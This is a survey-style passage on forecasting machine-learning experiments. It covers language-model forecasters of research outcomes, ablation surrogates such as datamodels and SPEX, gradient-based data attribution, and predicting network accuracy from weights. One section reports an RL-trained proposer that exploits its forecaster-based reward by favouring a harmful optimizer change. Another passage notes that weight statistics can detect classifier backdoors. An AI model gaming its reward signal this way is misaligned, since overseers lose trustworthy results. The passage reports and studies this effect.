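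Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out for another study. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each with a new idea and its baseline, and the system was right for 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. Someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

Training can also teach a model to forecast what a particular program will do. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks. Given a program's code and a summary of the data, the model predicts what the program will print, including any error message and the final validation score. More than half of the training programs had crashed, so the model, unlike NCPL, learned from many failures.

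The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 1,700 held-out programs. The methods in the last two rows use no language model. One copies the record of the most similar training program, and the other predicts the usual result for the task.

| Predictor | Type of error, or none | Printed output | Validation score within 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 86.4 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 57.2 | 41.1 | 18.6 |
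| Most similar program | 41.1 | 28.0 | 55.6 |
| Usual result for the task | 34.2 | – | 55.2 |

Most of MLE-World's large lead over the prompted model on validation scores comes from predicting scores that are normal for each task. The two simple rules get more than half of the scores right without using any information about what the new program does, and MLE-World beats them by about 23 percentage points. For printed output, its lead over copying is larger, about 50 points, because a one-line difference between programs can cause a completely different error.

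All 17 tasks appear in both the training and the test data. When Ko and colleagues left three tasks out of training, the model correctly predicted the printed output of 53.3 percent of the programs for those tasks, compared with 42.1 percent for DeepSeek. Much of what it learned is evidently specific to the tasks. Its accuracy also depends on how easily the result can be determined from the code. It predicted every syntax error in the test but did worst on programs that ran out of time, since running time depends on the model being trained, the data and the number of passes through the data.

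### When an agent learns from the forecasts

A forecaster that does well on past experiments can fail when an agent uses its forecasts to choose new ones. The agent will favour ideas that the forecaster overrates, and past records may contain few similar ideas. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured this effect while training a model to propose improvements to other language models.

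Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many proposals and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They estimate that testing 25,600 proposals in real experiments would cost over $16 million, so they instead based the reward on the forecasts of another language model, which had 100 real experiments in its prompt.

At first, that forecaster ranked two proposals correctly 72 percent of the time. After 128 training steps, with the same 100 records throughout, its accuracy had fallen to 37 percent, which is worse than guessing. For example, it overrated one harmful optimizer change for Nanochat. The share of Nanochat proposals that used the change rose from 30 to 79 percent.

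Lin and colleagues prevented most of this by periodically running the proposals with the highest forecasts and adding the results to the prompt. The forecaster's accuracy then stayed at or above 61 percent, and the share of proposals with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8 percent. The choice of experiments mattered as well as their number. With 200 real runs in each case, testing the top-rated proposals led to an average improvement of 0.017 bits per byte on new tasks, compared with 0.011 when they picked proposals at random. Without this training, the same model's proposals raised the loss by 0.008 on average.

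### Knowing which forecasts to trust

Forecasts are calibrated if they match outcomes on average. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. When it predicts a one-point gain for many changes, their average gain is one point.

Bansal and colleagues report that all five of their models underestimate large effects. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast about 1.2. Scaling the forecasts up to correct this would make them worse.

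Bansal and colleagues fitted a line that gives the typical forecast for each actual outcome. Even a calibrated forecaster will get a slope below 1, because extreme outcomes depend partly on things a forecaster cannot know. A calibrated forecaster's slope will equal its R². Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49 and a slope of 0.61, which is steeper than the 0.49 that calibration would give.

Someone using a forecast needs the line fitted the other way, which gives the average outcome for each forecast. Its slope is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 forecast a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. The slope for the other four models is between 0.62 and 0.72. By this measure, all five models' forecasts are too large, and a user would do better to scale them down.

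A laboratory also needs to know which individual forecasts it can rely on instead of running the experiment. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SciPredict* by testing 15 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. The models and experts also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment.

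The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. But it rose with the experts' ratings, so some questions were easier for the models too, though their own ratings did not show which ones. A laboratory using models like these would have done better to ask a human expert which forecasts to use.

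MLE-World first predicts the type of error, if any, and Ko and colleagues use the probability it assigns to the most likely type as a confidence score. All its predictions were more accurate when this score was higher. An agent that skipped real runs when confidence was high saved 30 to 40 percent of its execution time, with broadly similar final results. These results are compatible with those of *SciPredict*, because the models there rated their confidence on a five-point scale and had no special training on similar experiments.

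### Whether the model has already read the result

A correct forecast is poor evidence of forecasting ability if the result was in the model's training data. Researchers usually guard against this by testing on results published after the training data ends. Wen and colleagues tested on results published after 1 June 2024 and limited their search program to papers from before that date. Sehwag and colleagues used papers from after 31 March 2025 and turned off web search.

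Choosing pairs by date doesn't remove every problem. In Wen and colleagues' pairs, only one of the two ideas had to be new, so the model's training data could already include evidence of how well the other usually worked. Language models also wrote the descriptions of the ideas, and although they were told to leave out results, the wording may still contain hints. Leakage could explain the drop from 77 percent on published pairs to 63.6 percent on unpublished ones, but so could the small sample or the subject, since the unpublished ideas were all about ways of prompting language models.

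New experiments give better protection against results leaking into a model's training data. Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments, so no model could have been trained on the results. The competitions are old and public, though, so the training data may well have included information about what works on those datasets. A forecaster can legitimately use this information, but a laboratory working on a new problem can't count on having it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and have kept them private, which makes their modest results especially informative.

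Tests based on dates also stop working as newer models are released. Wen and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their evaluation because its training data ran to November 2024. A model from 2026 could have been trained on most of the papers in their test, so giving it the same questions would not show whether forecasting has improved.

The published figures don't form a trend either. Untrained models scored 52 percent in 2025 and Opus 5.5 scored 82 percent in 2026, but on different tasks. In the 2025 test, models had to predict which of two research methods would win across several benchmarks, and give the same answer in both orders. In the 2026 test, the model predicted whether a specific edit to a program it could see would help on a familiar task. The 2025 system's 77 percent and MLE-World's 77.9 percent are close only by coincidence, since the first measures choices between two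 answers and the second measures matches to a program's output. To measure progress, researchers have to give models of different ages the same unseen questions, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

### Reasons written beside a forecast

Unlike NCPL, a language model can write a readable reason next to its forecast, but even a sensible reason may have had no influence on the number. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, asked for the predicted score first and a one-line reason after it. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reason cannot have affected the score. The models also reasoned at length before answering. That earlier text can affect the forecast, but it may leave out something else that did.

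Wen and colleagues trained their most accurate system only on the outcomes of experiments, without explanations. They also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before it answered, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right choice. This version was 48.0 percent accurate, compared with 77.0 percent for training on outcomes alone. They suspect that much of the reasoning in the examples was unsound, since a model that is right about half the time will often reach the right answer by a bad argument. What the more accurate system learned from 6,000 results is stored in its parameters, and Wen and colleagues call the system a black box.

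Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason for a forecast is the real one by editing the description of the experiment. Suppose a model writes that the Muon variant will not help Nanochat because the standard recipe already uses Muon. Researchers could edit the description so that the recipe uses AdamW, change nothing else, and ask again. If that is the real reason, the forecast should rise. They should also make edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the project's name. If the forecast changes with the name but not with the optimizer, the stated reason is not the real one. They would need many such cases, because a single forecast could change for unrelated reasons.

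Wen and colleagues ran a test of the second kind by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas. The system's accuracy held up, so it does not seem to rely on prestige. The researchers also had a language model suggest features that set the system's preferred ideas apart from the others, and checked 289 of these suggestions. On average, the system was right for 81.3 percent of pairs when the suggested feature pointed to the winning idea and for 68.5 percent when it did not. The features it prefers include complexity and specialisation, but no single feature accounts for its accuracy. These comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than the test with laboratory names, because specialised ideas may differ from others in many ways.

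In a stricter test, people who cannot see the forecasts would read the model's written reasons and predict what it will forecast for new experiments. If they succeeded, the reasons would amount to a readable explanation. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues tried this, although Bansal's team already prompts the model to give a reason with every forecast.

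## Models fitted to thousands of ablations

A language model's forecast of an experiment can draw on anything in its training text, so it is hard to find out what the forecast depends on. Researchers can build a much simpler predictor by running thousands of ablations of one system and fitting a model whose only input is a list of the parts present each time. The parts can be training images, filters inside a network or words in a prompt. The recipe is the same in all these cases:

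1. Choose the parts and one number to predict, such as how clearly a classifier gets a particular photograph right.
2. Keep a random subset of the parts, remove the rest and record the number. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Fit a surrogate, a cheap model that imitates the result of the expensive experiment. Its input is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each part that was present.
4. Compare its predictions with the results for held-out subsets.

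### Predicting a network's output from its training images

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced this recipe for studying training data. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They predicted the network's margin on one test photograph, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means the network classifies the photograph correctly.

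Each experiment trained a network from scratch on a random half of the training images. The surrogate, which they call a datamodel, is a plain sum:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₀₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the subset and 0 if not. The weight θᵢ is how much including that image adds to the predicted margin. The surrogate has no information about what any image shows.

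A surrogate with 50,000 weights can easily fit the noise in the results, so Ilyas and colleagues used the LASSO, a regression that minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if most training images hardly matter for any one photograph. Without the penalty, a surrogate fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new results less accurately than one fitted to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

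Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 networks because each took only 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors trained about 40,000 networks a day. They used the same networks for every test photograph, since each network can classify all of them. They repeated the work with subsets of other sizes, which brought the total for CIFAR-10 to more than 3 million networks.

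To test the surrogates, the researchers drew new random halves of the training data, trained 100 networks on each half, and averaged the margins to remove most of the random variation between runs. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Part of that agreement arises because the figure pools many photographs, some of which are easy and others hard regardless of the training set. But the straight-line relationship also held for individual photographs.

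In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues started from the full training set and removed between 10 and 1,280 images that seemed especially relevant to a photograph, such as those with the largest weights or those most similar to it. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96, and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images. This is stronger evidence than the 0.99 because these training sets were quite unlike the random subsets used for fitting.

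It is surprising that a sum works at all, because training a network takes hundreds of steps and each step depends on all the earlier ones. Ilyas and colleagues write that they have very little justification for expecting a linear model to capture this. The formula is easy to state, but nobody has explained why it predicts so well.

### What the weights of a datamodel are good for

One use of these models is to find predictions that depend on very little data. For each of 300 random test photographs, Ilyas and colleagues used the weights to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify it. For about half the photographs, removing at most 250 images (0.5 percent of the training set) was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best alternative search method needed more than 600. Retraining without the chosen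 images confirmed the estimates for over 90 percent of the photographs.

The weights also helped reveal a flaw in the benchmark. For every test photograph, the researchers showed people the ten training images with the largest weights and asked whether any came from the same scene. For about 10 percent of the test set, more than half of the viewers said yes. A network can get these photographs right by remembering a near-copy. People can fully understand this finding because they can compare the images by eye once the weights have picked out a pair.

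The list of weights can also serve as a description of the photograph. If two photographs have similar lists, the model's predictions for them depend on largely the same training images. When Ilyas and colleagues grouped photographs by their lists, the members of a group usually shared visible features, such as pose and colouring. A person still had to look at each group and decide what its members had in common.

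### Components inside one network

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied the recipe to the components of a single trained network. Its method, COAR, needs no retraining. It sets the parameters of a random group of components to zero, runs the damaged network on an image and records the margin. It then fits one weight per component by ordinary linear regression.

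Shah and colleagues ran 50,000 ablations on a small image classifier with 2,306 components, each a filter that responds to some local pattern. Each ablation removed 10 percent of the filters. A larger classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, had 22,720 filters and needed 100,000 ablations. A third network, a transformer, had 82,944 components and needed 200,000.

On new random ablations of the same size, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.74 for the small classifier and 0.65 for the ResNet-50. A correlation of 0.65 is an R² of about 0.42, so the weights account for less than half of the variance. Removing each component alone and adding up the effects gave a correlation of only 0.34. When the researchers removed 15 percent of the small classifier's filters instead of the 10 percent used in fitting, the correlation fell only from 0.74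 to 0.68.

The meaning of the weights depends on what "removing" a component means. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component's parameters to zero does not take it out of the network. The later layers still receive a signal from it, which can be unlike any they received during training. A large weight may therefore partly reflect how much this unfamiliar signal disrupts the rest of the network.

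The weights were still good enough to guide changes to the networks. Shah and colleagues removed the components whose weights on a few target images differed most reliably from their weights on other images. Removing eight filters from the ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66 to 20 percent and left its overall accuracy about the same. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on the group of people it had classified least accurately from 47 to 85 percent, but lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5 percent. These edits test the weights on deliberate interventions, where a surrogate's errors are most likely to show, but they don't reveal what any of the filters does.

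### When two parts can replace each other

Removing components one at a time can mislead. Suppose a network's output is 1 if component A or component B is present, and 0 if both are missing. Removing either one from the full network changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time method gives both components a weight of zero and wrongly predicts that removing both is harmless. A sum of weights also leaves out the fact that each component matters only when the other is missing.

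Suppose that each component is present in half of the ablations, independently of the other. The best weight for A is the average output with A present minus the average output with A absent. The output is always 1 with A present and averages 1/2 with A absent, because B is then present half the time. A's weight is therefore 1/2, and by the same reasoning so is B's. The best linear surrogate is 1/4 + A/2 + B/2, where A and B are each 1 or 0.

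| A | B | Actual output | Linear surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The actual output has a variance of 3/16, and the surrogate's mean squared error is 1/16, so the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance. More ablations would not help, because the weights are already the best possible. The remaining third comes from an interaction between A and B, an effect of the combination that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce. Adding a term for the product AB lets the surrogate match the output exactly, as A + B − AB.

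The weights for the same network also depend on how many components the experimenter keeps, because A matters only when B is missing. If each component is kept 90 percent of the time, B is rarely missing, so the best weight for each falls to 0.1 and the linear surrogate explains only 18 percent of the variance. If each is kept 10 percent of the time, the weights rise to 0.9 and the surrogate explains 95 percent.

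Ilyas and colleagues describe the same effect in training data. Suppose the test photograph shows a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains nearly all the training images, enough similar planes always remain, so the surrogate gives no single one much weight, even though together they matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, which reveals its effect. Larger subsets work better for an unusual photograph that depends on just a few training images. In one case, surrogates fitted to subsets with 10 percent of the training images picked out a set of near-duplicates that those fitted to 50 percent subsets had missed.

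An interaction between two components adds one term to the surrogate. Among n components there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, or about 258 million for the 22,720 filters of the ResNet-50, and groups of three or more can have separate effects too. In the worst case, an exact surrogate needs a term for each of the 2^n subsets, which is about a million billion terms for just 50 components. A correct surrogate can therefore be far too long for anyone to read, even though each term is as simple as −AB.

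### Searching for the interactions that matter

Most of those terms may be close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to find interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs of a language model. The inputs are words, sentences or patches of an image, and each ablation hides some of them. One example is a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own weight treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive, although the praise comes from the two words together.

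SPEX rewrites the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of parts. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's parts are present. In the two-component example, the sum has a constant of 3/4 and three terms of size 1/4, one each for A, B and the pair. Each of the three terms explains a third of the variance, so a surrogate without the pair term can explain at most two thirds.

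SPEX uses an error-correcting code, rather than chance, to choose which combinations of words to hide. Such codes let a receiver repair a garbled message. Here, the code lets SPEX work out which groups have large terms without testing every group. Its surrogates reproduced the language models' outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that ignore interactions. For a text with 100 parts, it needs around 20,000 runs of the model, which is few compared with the 75 million possible groups of five but still a lot of computation for a large model.

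Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*. They had noticed that the members of a strong interaction usually have strong effects too. When a group was among the strongest terms, so were more than 80 percent of the groups formed by leaving out one member. Decision trees suit this pattern because a tree splits on one part first and then looks for further effects within each branch. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost, to the ablation results and then converts the trees into a list of interaction terms.

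In these tests, about 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full list. The LASSO without interactions stopped improving as Butler and colleagues added runs, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. This suggests that the linear surrogate was limited by its lack of interaction terms, as in the two-component example, rather than by a shortage of data.

ProxySPEX depends on strong interactions having strong members, but they don't always have them. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is present. If each is present half the time, neither has an average effect, and the pair accounts for all of the variance. A tree built one split at a time gains nothing by splitting first on either component, so it can miss the interaction. Butler and colleagues measured how often the pattern holds on two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, so it is unclear how common exceptions are on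 other tasks.

Butler and colleagues also tried ProxySPEX on the other kinds of parts. Among CIFAR-10 training images, it separated redundant groups, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, from groups whose joint effect is larger than that sum. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, the parts were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Accounting for interactions also let them remove more heads than the LASSO weights did.

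### Replacing retraining with a derivative

Hundreds of thousands of retrainings are possible for a network that trains in 17 seconds, but not for a language model with billions of parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid nearly all of the retraining with calculus. They give each training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, so that removing the example means setting its weight to 0. An algorithm then goes backwards through the whole training run, step by step, and adds up each example's contribution to get the derivative of the final model's output with respect to that example's weight. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

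Datamodels predict the average result over many random starts. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random start and the order of the data, so retraining on different data shows exactly how a particular model would have changed. They removed random groups of 1 percent of the training examples, retrained with the same random choices and compared the outputs with their method's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier approximations. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

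A derivative describes small changes, and the predictions get worse as the removed share grows towards 20 percent. They can also fail in cases like the two-component example. If A and B can take values between 0 and 1 and the output is A + B − AB, both derivatives are zero when both components are fully present, so the method, like removing parts one at a time, would give no warning that losing both is serious. Testing it with random removals of 1 percent would hardly ever reveal the problem, because they rarely take out all copies of something.

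MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivatives only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and analyse only the training after that, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data.

MAGIC's main limitation is that it needs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 15 minutes on an A100, so all 10,000 test photographs would take 104 days. The 300,000 networks behind the datamodels took the equivalent of about 59 days and covered every photograph. MAGIC therefore saves a lot of computation when studying a few test examples on a large model, but not when studying every test example on a small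 one.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining test examples. A backward pass for a weighted combination of examples takes no more computation than a pass for one. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses a limited number of combinations and reconstructs each example's influences from them. With 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 passes gave an average correlation of 0.34 and 100 passes gave 0.45, compared with 0.91 for all 500. On a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the figures were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.995. SPELL clearly beat random combinations, which reached 0.25 on the photographs with 50 passes, but high accuracy still requires many more passes.

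### Whether influences carry over to larger models

Researchers can use less compute by studying a small model and assuming that a large one responds to data in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms chose the other four. They then checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss on a test also gave the largest model a low loss.

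The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less computation than the largest models, generally correlated closely with the largest models' losses. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computation, still worked well on four of the six tests but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets. Each correlation is based on only ten very different datasets, so the result may not extend to small changes to a single dataset.

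On two multiple-choice tests, the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this relationship. The agreement was weaker for single questions than for whole tests. It was high for most questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but much less reliable for questions in SQuAD.

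Khaddaj and colleagues studied the influence of single training examples on image classifiers, using TRAK, an approximation that takes little compute. Weights computed from a network 1,000 times smaller predicted the behavior of the largest ImageNet model almost as well as weights computed from that model itself, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21. Because both correlations are low, the comparison covers only the small part of the influence that TRAK captures. The rest might carry over less well between networks of different sizes, and Khaddaj and colleagues say that better methods could behave differently.

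Choosing training data was more demanding. Data selected for the 760-million-parameter model using datamodels of smaller language models always beat a random choice, but the benefit began to shrink once the smaller model used about a quarter of the large model's computation. The largest language model in the study is also small by current standards, so the study provides no direct evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

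### Weights that have a meaning but no summary

A person can state what each weight in these surrogates means. A datamodel weight of 0.02 means that including a given training image raises the predicted margin on a given photograph by 0.02, over random training subsets of a fixed size. As with the terms of the Chinchilla law, a critic can dispute a single weight, in this case by retraining without the image. Anyone can reproduce a prediction by adding up a column in a spreadsheet.

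But there are far too many weights to read. The 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 have 500 million possible weights, and the surrogates that Ilyas and colleagues fitted for the 50,000 training images have another 2.5 billion. Most of these weights are zero, but the list still contains no general statement such as "photographs of planes depend on the colour of the sky". ProxySPEX has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because its 200 terms describe how a model responds to one text, and another text needs a new list.

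Ilyas and colleagues looked for repeated patterns in the weights of their datamodels, since a short list of patterns could replace the long list of weights. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that capture the most variation, but the top 500 directions explained only half of it. By comparison, ten directions were enough to explain 90 percent of the variation in the internal features of an ordinary trained network.

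Results from Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. They computed the full table of influences for 500 photographs, then picked the 100 patterns that should work best when every photograph counts equally. Predictions from these patterns had a correlation of 0.52 with the results of real retraining, compared with 0.91 for the full table. Another set of 100 patterns accounted for over 97 percent of the sum of the table's squared values, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.34. The photographs with the largest influences contribute most to that sum, so a summary can account for nearly all of it and still be poor for most photographs.

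These results rule out only one kind of summary, in which every photograph's influences are a mix of a few shared patterns. The surrogates contain no information about what the images show, so a short description in those terms could still exist.

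## Learning from the weights and training histories of many networks

Ablation studies record a network's outputs and ignore most of what training produces. Each run leaves a file of weights, the parameters that scale the signals between neurons, and often checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. With enough of these files, researchers can train one network to predict the properties of others. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to about 2020, when the first such predictors appeared.

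The data for this work comes from a model zoo, a collection of trained networks kept with their settings and scores. A predictor that uses the networks' weights might identify which of two runs with identical settings turned out better, because their weights differ. NCPL predicts a run from its settings alone, so it has to make the same prediction for both.

### Why the order of the neurons matters

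Consider a tiny network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

output = 5·max(0, 2x) + 7·max(0, 3x)

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, and its file lists the weights as 2, 3, 5, 7. Swapping the two neurons changes the list to 3, 2, 7, 5. Every entry is different, but the network's output is the same for every x. A predictor that takes the weights as a plain list could predict different accuracies for the two files. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10^89 possible orders, far more than the number of networks any training collection could contain.

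Which reorderings are harmless depends on how the layers connect. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, adds the outputs of some layers together, so the channels (the image equivalent of neurons) in those layers must be reordered in the same way. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, count only 12 groups of channels that can be reordered independently, although the network has 20 convolution layers.

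One approach is to describe each layer by statistics that don't depend on the order of its weights, such as their mean, variance and percentiles. According to Städeli and colleagues, Unterthiner and colleagues showed in 2020 that such simple statistics can be used to predict a trained network's accuracy without running it on any data.

Harmful reorderings also leave these statistics unchanged. Swapping the 5 and the 7 in the tiny network changes its output at x = 1 from 31 to 29, but the mean and variance of that layer's weights stay the same. Shuffling millions of weights within each layer of a good classifier would almost certainly reduce it to guessing, but the predictor would still forecast the original accuracy. The predictor can only detect traces that training leaves in the distribution of the weights, such as their overall size.

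The other answer is to build the symmetry into the predictor, so that its output can change only when a reordering of neurons changes what the network computes. A graph metanetwork does this by treating the network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each connection. Each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections only relabels the graph, so the prediction stays the same.

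### From 11 million weights to a predicted accuracy

Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, used this pipeline to predict the accuracy of image classifiers:

1. Train many ResNet-18 networks, each with about 11 million weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Vary the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Save 8,000 checkpoints with their test accuracies.
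2. Turn each checkpoint into a graph of 10,125 nodes and about 1.4 million edges. Each edge holds all the weights between two channels.
3. Pass information between neighbouring nodes, then merge all the nodes of a layer into one. This leaves 43 nodes and 50 edges, so further processing takes little computation.
4. Convert the small graph into one number, the predicted accuracy, and train the metanetwork to reduce its error.
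5. Compare its predictions with the measured accuracies of held-out checkpoints.

The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 0.90 means that 95 percent of pairs are in the right order. The flat metanetwork skips the merging in step 3. The merging version in the table is a variant that needs less computation because it uses averages over rows and columns of weights in the first stage. The last two zoos contain vision transformers, another kind of image classifier. In the last zoo, the test networks have architectures that are not in the predictor's training data.

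| Zoo | Layer statistics | Flat metanetwork | Metanetwork with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, a tenth of the training data | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-18, all the training data | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Transformers with about 21 million weights | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Transformers of varying size | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.863 |

The merging metanetwork is the best or joint best method in every row, but the layer statistics come surprisingly close. They beat the flat metanetwork on both sets of transformers, even though they contain no information about which neurons connect to each other. They did even better at predicting how well the ResNet-18 networks perform on corrupted images, where Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report a τ of 0.864 for the statistics and 0.870 for their best metanetwork.

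Layer statistics could also detect backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a classifier to control its answers. For three kinds of attack, the statistics ranked a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 98.6 to 99.9 percent of the time. The flat metanetwork did no better than chance on one attack and barely better on another.

Much of what these predictors use therefore seems to be in the distribution of the weights. To test how much of it is just the size of the weights, one could fit a predictor to a single number per network, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and see how far τ falls. Any improvement the full metanetwork makes over a predictor given that norm and the other layer statistics might come from subtle patterns.

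### Learned codes for weights

Software can also learn its own summary of the weights. SANE (2024) cuts a network's weights into short pieces, compresses each piece into 128 numbers and learns to rebuild the original weights from them. Researchers average these numbers across all the pieces and fit a linear formula that predicts the network's accuracy from the averages. Nobody has names for the 128 numbers, as with the pendulum variables.

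SANE's developers handled the neuron symmetry by training it on copies of each network with the neurons reordered, which encourages similar codes for equivalent networks but doesn't guarantee them. On the full ResNet-18 zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, SANE reached a τ of 0.633, well below the score from the layer statistics. They attribute the low score mainly to having about a fifth as much training data as SANE's developers used.

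Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, tried to get around the shortage of data by using networks that other people had already trained. They downloaded 2,000 vision models, with 171 billion weights in total, from the public site Hugging Face. The names of nearly a third of the models did not indicate their architecture. Without knowing the architecture, the team could not tell which reorderings would leave a network's behavior unchanged, so they had to drop the reordered copies.

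The new encoder was often better at generating weights for new networks but worse at predicting accuracy. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, its codes explained 69 percent of the variance in test accuracy, compared with 92 percent for an encoder trained on a collection of such networks made in the lab. The gap was about 5 percentage points for networks trained on two harder sets of photographs.

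Even the high figures may reflect only how long each network had trained. Falk and colleagues tested the codes on checkpoints from seven points in training, between the first and the 25th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The laboratory-trained codes also explained over 99 percent of the variance in the epoch number. Accuracy usually rises steeply over the first epochs, so a predictor based only on training time could score well. Predicting accuracy from the epoch number alone would show how well such a predictor does, and testing the codes on networks from the same epoch would show whether they contain any other information about accuracy.

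### When a zoo's members differ only in their random seed

According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, earlier zoos of ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers varied only the random seed. Fully trained networks in such a zoo tend to be nearly alike. Städeli and colleagues studied two seed-only zoos of smaller classifiers, in which the final accuracies had standard deviations below one percentage point.

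Final accuracy varies within such a zoo only because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A predictor trained on the finished networks can therefore learn only seed noise, the differences in weights that result from this randomness, which doesn't help in choosing a learning rate or an architecture. If the zoo also includes earlier checkpoints, the predictor can instead learn to recognize how long each network had been trained, and its score will look much better.

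Newer model zoos vary the settings, and some vary the architecture too. Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 vision transformers, using the same 12 recipes for each of 100 architectures. The recipes combined four amounts of training data with three learning rates. They held out whole architectures and scored how well a predictor ranked the 12 networks within each one, so recognising a larger network didn't improve the score.

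Their encoder reached an average τ of 0.80 on seven unseen architectures, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier metanetwork. On eight architectures larger than any in its training set, it reached 0.75, compared with 0.58. They trained each predictor only once, but these gaps are large. Much of the encoder's performance comes from a step that exchanges information between distant layers. Removing that step from a small version of the encoder lowered its τ on the seven architectures from 0.71 to 0.33.

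But varying the settings creates a different shortcut. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so a predictor might infer the weight decay from the size of the weights, and the accuracy from the weight decay. In Kozyra and Bronstein's zoo, the same 12 recipes recur in every architecture. One could rank the recipes by their average loss on the training architectures and use that order for every new architecture, without looking at any weights. More training data usually helps, so this rule might do quite well. Kozyra and Bronstein compare their encoder with other metanetworks and with always predicting the average, but neither comparison tests for this shortcut.

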